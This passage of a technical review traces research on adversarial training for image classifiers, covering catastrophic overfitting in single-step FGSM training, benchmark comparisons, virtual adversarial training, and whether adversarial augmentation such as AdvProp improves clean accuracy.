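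When the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal, so r is 1 and the method uses the maximum step size. With the paper's settings at ε = 8/255, the maximum is 0.063 and α₀ is 0.02, so the step size shrinks to 0.04 when r is 0.5 and to 0.02 when r is 0. The method then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and this step size.

Teymourian and colleagues credit both the adaptive size and the variety added by random draws, but their tests mainly support the first. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 45.56% with the full method, 45.35% without the random draws and 17.23% without the adaptive size.

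*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, even before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. Its remedy is a penalty that discourages such examples.

### Drifting weights, and an unsettled cause

These accounts describe the distorted loss but not why training moves towards it. To find out, Pan kept a running average of the network's weights alongside the current ones. The averaged network stayed robust throughout the collapse, with 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD. He then tested weights along a straight line from the averaged ones to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the line, while accuracy under PGD fell by about 70% of its value.

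On this account, the training loss hardly distinguishes a robust network from a collapsed one, so training does not correct the weights once they start to drift. Tramèr and colleagues made a similar point in 2017 when they described a degenerate minimum. Pan adds evidence that the two states can lie close together, with no barrier between them.

Pan's setup may partly explain the flatness. FGSM accuracy doubled during the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, which suggests that the training loss fell considerably. Pan trained with label smoothing, which assigns some of the target probability to wrong labels and so keeps the loss well above zero. A given improvement is therefore a smaller percentage of the loss. Pan's remedy, replacing the weights with their average when robustness drops, also failed for plain FGSM training, the case he had used to measure the drift.

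Researchers broadly agree that the loss becomes highly nonlinear around the images during a collapse, but they don't agree on what starts it. Teymourian and colleagues write that a comprehensive understanding of the mechanism "remains elusive".

### What this means for the early experiments

In later work, the near-linearity behind FGSM becomes a condition that must hold throughout training. While it holds across the allowed perturbations, one gradient is enough to find a nearly worst-case perturbation, so single-step training comes close to training against the worst case.

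Whether single-step training gives robustness depends a great deal on ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples without a random start, and it kept 42.1% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 and 30.6% at 4/255. Kurakin and colleagues had trained with perturbations of up to 16/255 in 2016, so their networks' failure against iterative attacks is not evidence against single-step training at small ε.

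On MNIST, Wong and colleagues succeeded with a single-gradient method at ε = 0.3, so the 0.25 used in 2014 was not too large for such a method. But the 2014 training had no random start, and its stopping rule would favour a collapsed network, because the FGSM error on validation images falls during a collapse. The final FGSM error of 17.9% was far above the clean error, which is unlike the typical collapse but doesn't rule out milder gradient masking.

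A check can now take almost no extra computation. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient used for the attack with the gradient at the finished adversarial example, which the training step can supply without an extra backward pass. In one run, their similarity began to fall about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. But even PGD on held-out images can fail as a check. Pan reports one network that still did well under PGD on the validation images after its robustness on the test images had collapsed.

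### Single-step and multi-step training today

Differences in architecture, training time and extra data make published results hard to compare. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) therefore retrained more than twenty methods under one protocol, with 18-layer residual networks, 100 epochs and no additional data. They tested the retrained models with AutoAttack, which combines two improved versions of PGD with two other attacks and needs no tuning. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence.

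The table also includes three of the stronger recent methods. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) starts each attack from gradients accumulated earlier in training. NuAT penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images across a whole batch. LIET removes label information from the starting perturbation. The last row is Pan's later method, which penalizes differences between outputs on clean and adversarial images in two ways and resets the weights to their average if accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best. All accuracies are under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

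| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| Shortest harmful step (Kim and colleagues) | 38.33% | 18.83% | 11.94% | 35 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
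| Prior-guided start | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 44 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the protocol keeps the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD on validation images, usually one from before the collapse. So every result in the table depends on a multi-step attack to choose which version to keep, even where training used a single-step attack.

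The best single-step methods now match multi-step training on these datasets in about half the time or less. On CIFAR-10, the gap between Pan's method and PGD is 0.04 points, far smaller than the variation between seeds. Pan and Yao also report 44.33% for PGD without weight averaging, but the single-step methods used averaging, so PGD with averaging is the fairer comparison. Pan is an author of both LIET and the benchmark, so an independent replication would make the ranking more convincing. His newest method did not collapse in any of four CIFAR-10 runs, but by his calculation that result is consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

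Other recent results also suggest that single-step training can give robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) varies the norm of the single-step attack and reports 49.62% on CIFAR-10 under the same benchmark, after adding a noisy start and a consistency term. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) continued training from an already robust network and found that PGD beat FGSM by only 0.08 points at ε = 4/255 and 1.22 points at 8/255, while taking 4.2 times as long.

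Testing with PGD alone can still make a network look more robust than it is. The network trained with Kim and colleagues' method kept 51.46% accuracy under 50-step PGD, 13 points more than under AutoAttack.

Single-step methods that work on the usual datasets don't always work on others, either. NuAT came close to multi-step training on CIFAR-10 but fell to about half its accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack for N-FGSM and 35.54% for their own method. They searched for better settings for the older methods but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

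## 2015 to 2026: whether adversarial augmentation improves accuracy on ordinary data

The other early claim was that training on adversarial examples regularizes a network and so reduces its mistakes on unaltered data. The evidence from 2013 and 2014 was small improvements on MNIST. Later work tested the claim on larger datasets and with better controls.

### Single-step training on MNIST and CIFAR-10

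Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, treated the procedure as robust optimization, the search for solutions that still work when the input data are slightly wrong. They approximated the worst perturbation with one gradient step and trained on the perturbed images alone.

Training with max-norm perturbations raised a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST from 99.09% to 99.33%, or 24 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. If the two networks' mistakes were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 13 images. Perturbations limited in L2 norm gave 99.28%, and changing only the most sensitive pixel of each image gave 99.16%.

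Shaham and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.79% to 91.36% with adversarial perturbations, but they had switched off the code that flips half the training images from left to right. The page they took the network from lists its accuracy as 92.45%, so flipping appears to have added about 1.7 points, roughly three times as much as the perturbations. They didn't report whether the perturbations still helped with flipping switched on.

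### Virtual adversarial training

Adversarial training needs the correct label to compute the loss. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) replaced that label with the network's current prediction. Their method, VAT, penalizes the network when a small perturbation changes its predicted probabilities, whether or not the prediction was right.

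Let p(x) be the list of probabilities that the network gives the labels for image x. VAT measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(r) = Σₖ pₖ(x) log [ pₖ(x) / pₖ(x + r) ]

which is zero when the two lists are the same and positive otherwise. The training loss is

average L(θ, x, y) over labelled images + α · average of max D(r) over all images, with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε

The second term does not use the label y, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. The network learns the classes from the labelled images, while this term penalizes changes in its predictions near any image, labelled or not.

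FGSM can't find the perturbation here. D is at its minimum at r = 0, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction. For small r, however, D is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where the matrix H describes how sharply D curves in each direction. The worst perturbation points in the direction of greatest curvature. One can find it by starting with a random direction and multiplying repeatedly by H, which turns the vector towards that direction. The algorithm does this without computing H:

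1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the image a tiny distance along d, and compute the gradient of D with respect to the perturbation at that point. This is proportional to Hd.
3. Rescale the gradient to length ε and use it as r.
4. Add D(r) to the loss, treating r and the prediction on the clean image as constants.

One multiplication proved enough in practice, and the whole method takes at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

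Logistic regression again shows what the penalty does. If the network gives one of two labels probability p, the penalty is approximately

½ p(1 − p) ε² ‖w‖₂²

This is L2 weight decay multiplied by a factor that depends on the image. The factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the penalty nearly vanishes on images that the model classifies confidently. Unlike in adversarial training, this happens even when the model is wrong, because VAT doesn't use the label.

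In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) compared the method with several controls. The MNIST networks had four hidden layers and no access to the layout of the pixels. The CIFAR-10 network was convolutional, and its baseline version already used dropout. The researchers tuned each MNIST method on held-out images and averaged results over repeated runs.

| Training | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 error |
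|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.11% | 6.67% |
| Random perturbations | 0.84% | 6.30% |
| Adversarial, max norm | 0.79% | not reported |
| Adversarial, L2 norm | 0.71% | not reported |
| VAT | 0.64% | 5.81% |

Random perturbations produced more than half of VAT's improvement on MNIST and over two fifths of it on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they came within about five test images of the accuracy of max-norm adversarial training. This fits poorly with the 2014 statement that noise did not reproduce the regularizing effect. The experiments differed, however, because the random perturbations here were part of a penalty on changes in the network's predictions, whereas the 2014 controls trained on noisy images with copied labels. Still, a good part of the benefit evidently comes from making the output smoother around each image, even in random directions.

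The rest of the advantage of virtual adversarial training (VAT) over random perturbations comes from the choice of direction. Miyato and colleagues tested whether random perturbations did worse only because they make the training gradient noisier. They averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at each step. This reduced the noise to VAT's level early in training, but VAT still did better.

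VAT helped most when labels were scarce. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues used it to reduce the error on MNIST from 21.98% to 2.33% with 100 labelled images and the rest unlabelled. With 3,000 labels, the error fell from 4.32% to 1.25%. Much of this gain comes from the unlabelled images, which the ordinary network never saw. The 2017 experiments better isolate the effect of adversarial perturbations, because they compare VAT with random perturbations that used the same unlabelled images. With 100 labels, the error was 6.81% for random perturbations and 1.36% for VAT, a gap of 5.45 points, compared with 0.2 points with all the labels.

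Ordinary augmentation, in the form of shifting and flipping the images, also lowered VAT's error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 14.18% to 11.36%. Miyato and colleagues concluded that the effects of VAT and ordinary augmentation overlap little. But they gave no result for the same network with shifts and flips alone, so their figures don't show how much VAT adds to ordinary augmentation.

### Perturbing words

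Adversarial augmentation is difficult with text because words can't be changed by small amounts. A language model first turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the perturbation can be added to those numbers. As with the hidden-layer perturbations of 2013 and 2014, the perturbed values usually don't correspond to any real input, and the embeddings need a fixed scale so that the network can't weaken the perturbation by enlarging them.

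Miyato, Andrew Dai and Goodfellow applied VAT to text classification in 2016, again with unlabelled data. Kurakin and colleagues list that work among studies where adversarial training improved test accuracy. Two later methods, FreeLB and SMART, perturb embeddings during the fine-tuning of a large pretrained language model. Their developers reported better scores on ordinary language benchmarks. Fine-tuning often involves training a very large network on a small labelled dataset, where one would expect a regularizer to help.

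### A loss of accuracy on ImageNet

In the first large-scale test, adversarial training instead reduced accuracy on ordinary images. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on single-step adversarial examples, its clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. The accuracy of a deeper version fell from 78.7% to 78.1%. With 50,000 test images, Inception v3's loss of 0.8 points is about three standard errors, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

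"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" suggested that adversarial training was still acting as a regularizer but that the ImageNet network didn't need one. A regularizer narrows the gap between training and test error, but it also makes the training images harder to fit. Narrowing the gap matters more on a small dataset, where the network fits the training images almost perfectly. The best ImageNet networks of the time still made many errors on their training images, so the increase in training error could outweigh the benefit.

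This would also explain the successes on MNIST, but the evidence for it on ImageNet is incomplete. Kurakin and colleagues did not report the training errors that would test it directly, and one of their other results counts against it. If too much regularization had lowered the accuracy, removing some of it should have helped. But when they switched off dropout, label smoothing or both in the adversarially trained network, its clean accuracy fell by another 0.1 to 0.5 points.

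Clean accuracy also depended on the kind of perturbation, though none of the methods compared raised it. After 90,000 training steps, the ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 76.8%. Training on FGSM examples built from the true label lowered this to 74.9%, while steps towards a random label gave 76.4% and random noise about 76.5%. An attack that rescaled the whole gradient to L2 length ε left accuracy at 76.8%, but its perturbations were tiny because ε limited the change to the entire image, whereas FGSM applies that limit to each pixel.

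### Features that help accuracy and hurt robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave a different reason why clean accuracy might fall. They argued that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can lie in the data, in which case neither a larger network nor more training examples would remove it.

They constructed a problem with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and d + 1 input values. The value x₁ equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d values comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Any one of these d values is almost useless for predicting the label, but their average is a strong predictor.

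Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The average of the weak values has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that predicts the label from the average's sign is right 99.87% of the time. An adversary who may change each value by ε = 0.06 can move the mean to −0.03y, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn 1 into −1.

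No classifier can have both advantages. Consider an input where x₁ is 1 and the weak values point to −1. Without an attack, it comes from an example with the label −1 whose x₁ happens to be wrong, which is the case for 5% of such examples. Under attack, the same kind of input comes from examples with the label 1 whose x₁ is right, which is 95% of them. The classifier can't tell the two apart, and each time it gets the attacked input right it gets the natural one wrong. Since the attacked inputs are 19 times as common, a classifier with a clean error of δ can have a robust accuracy of at most

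0.95/0.05 · δ = 19δ

A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%.

The theorem holds even with unlimited data, but only when no feature is both highly predictive and robust. Natural images may not meet this condition, since people seem to recognize objects accurately despite small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people do worse than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore brittle features that the models use. They added that current networks might depend on such features even where a perfect robust classifier exists. Ilyas and colleagues later trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, and their results support the assumption that CIFAR-10 contains many predictive but brittle features.

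*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes the same conflict in terms of test conditions. Any correlation that predicts the label can improve a model's accuracy on data like the training data, but a robust model must give up correlations that break when conditions change. The paper argues from theory and does not test adversarial augmentation, but its argument suggests that a network could lose accuracy on familiar images and gain it on unusual ones.

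### The amount of data and the size of ε

Tsipras and colleagues also examined adversarial training as data augmentation. They trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet, using L2 perturbations of several sizes. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. The advantage shrank as they added images, and eventually standard training did better.

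That pattern fits both explanations. A regularizer helps less when there is more data to prevent overfitting. In the constructed problem, more data also let the network learn the weak features that adversarial training would make it ignore. The clearest gains came on MNIST, and Tsipras and colleagues suggested that ignoring small pixel changes may help more with recognizing digits than with the objects in the other datasets.

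Clean accuracy also depended strongly on ε. The table shows their results for max-norm PGD training on the full datasets. The mixed batches contained half clean and half adversarial examples.

| Dataset and ε | Ordinary | Mixed batches | Adversarial only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.43% | 99.36% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.31% | 99.22% | 98.99% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 99.17% | 97.37% |
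| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 90.13% | 89.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20% | 88.27% | 86.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 84.72% | 79.57% |

The best MNIST result, with mixed batches at ε = 0.1, was 12 fewer mistakes, a difference of about one standard error. At ε = 0.3, the usual setting for robustness, training on adversarial examples alone nearly quadrupled the error on clean images. On CIFAR-10, every max-norm setting reduced clean accuracy. Mixing in clean images recovered some of this accuracy but usually reduced robust accuracy by a similar amount.

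Someone who wants accuracy would therefore choose a different ε from someone who wants robustness. When Miyato and colleagues tuned max-norm adversarial training for clean accuracy on MNIST, they searched only between 0.05 and 0.1, well below the 0.25 used in 2014. But the best perturbation can also be large enough to see. With few labels on CIFAR-10, VAT was most accurate with perturbations so large that the images were "on the verge of total corruption", and larger ones lowered its accuracy. VAT used the network's own prediction as the target, so it did not train on damaged images with copied labels that no longer fit them.

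### Separate normalization for clean and adversarial images

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, raised clean accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset. They attributed earlier losses in accuracy to a mismatch between clean and adversarial images.

The mismatch matters because of batch normalization, which standardizes the values inside the network over each batch and then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time, the network standardizes with averages of the means and variances from training. If clean and adversarial images produce values with different means and variances, the statistics of a mixed batch match neither, and the network later applies them to clean images. Kurakin and colleagues had used such mixed batches on ImageNet.

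AdvProp, the method that Xie and colleagues proposed, gives the network a second set of normalization layers. One training step works as follows:

1. Take a clean batch and compute PGD perturbations for it, running the network with the second set of layers.
2. Run the clean images through the network with the main set, and the adversarial images with the second set.
3. Add the two losses with equal weight, and update the parameters.

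The network uses all its other weights for both kinds of image. After training, the second set is discarded, so the final network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

A simpler experiment had supported the mismatch hypothesis. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized convolutional network, reached 78.2% accuracy on clean images when trained only on adversarial ones, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. When Xie and colleagues switched to clean images for the last part of training, accuracy recovered to within 0.2 points of the ordinary network. The same schedule raised the much larger EfficientNet-B7 from 84.5% to 84.8%. Features learned from adversarial images were evidently of some use once the network had readjusted to clean ones.

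AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy further, to 85.2%. Networks smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points, while those larger than B4 gained at least 0.6. This would be expected if larger networks overfit more and so benefit more from a regularizer. All the networks, including the baselines, were trained with AutoAugment, a set of image alterations chosen by automated search. The gain therefore came on top of strong ordinary augmentation, which makes it better evidence than the 2015 CIFAR-10 result.

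Xie and colleagues tried values of ε from 1 to 4 on the 255-step scale and reported the best result for each network. Choosing the best of several runs inflates the gain somewhat, but the 0.7-point gain is about three standard errors on 50,000 images.

The improvements on unusual images were much larger:

| Test set for EfficientNet-B7 | Measure | Ordinary | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | accuracy | 84.5% | 85.2% |
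| ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other corruptions) | corruption error, lower is better | 59.4% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs) | accuracy | 37.7% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures) | accuracy | 21.8% | 26.6% |

These results don't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which concerns one classifier that must be both accurate and robust. AdvProp in effect trains two classifiers that share most of their weights, and keeps the one for clean images. In the theorem's constructed problem, the adversarial classifier would have to ignore the weak features, but the clean one could still use them. Separate scales and shifts would let a deep network do something similar by strengthening a channel in one mode and suppressing it in the other. This plausibly explains why the conflict disappears, but better accuracy alone doesn't rule out the narrower explanation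 that the statistics were wrong.

### The cost of the extra accuracy

With five attack steps, AdvProp needs five passes through the network to make each adversarial batch and two more to train on the clean and adversarial images. That is about seven times the computation of ordinary training for the same number of epochs. With a single attack step, the weakest setting, it is about three times.

An EfficientNet-B6 trained with AdvProp was 0.3 points more accurate than an ordinary B7 and needs only about half the computation to classify an image, which is a clear advantage for someone who will run the network many times. But training the B6 with AdvProp would take roughly 1.5 to 3.5 times as much computation as training the B7 ordinarily, depending on the number of attack steps. Comparing networks of the same design doesn't show whether that computation would have improved accuracy more if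 used for longer ordinary training or a larger network.

*Fast AdvProp* (2022) tried to reduce this extra computation while keeping the benefits. It also tested the original method on ResNet-50, an older and less accurate network, and found gains of 0.8 points on ImageNet and 6.5 points on ImageNet-C. The improvement is therefore not limited to EfficientNets or to the most accurate networks.

A limited search found no test from 2025 or 2026 that compares the clean accuracy of adversarial augmentation and strong ordinary augmentation at equal training compute. It remains unknown whether adversarial augmentation is worth the computation for current networks, which often train on far more data than ImageNet contains.
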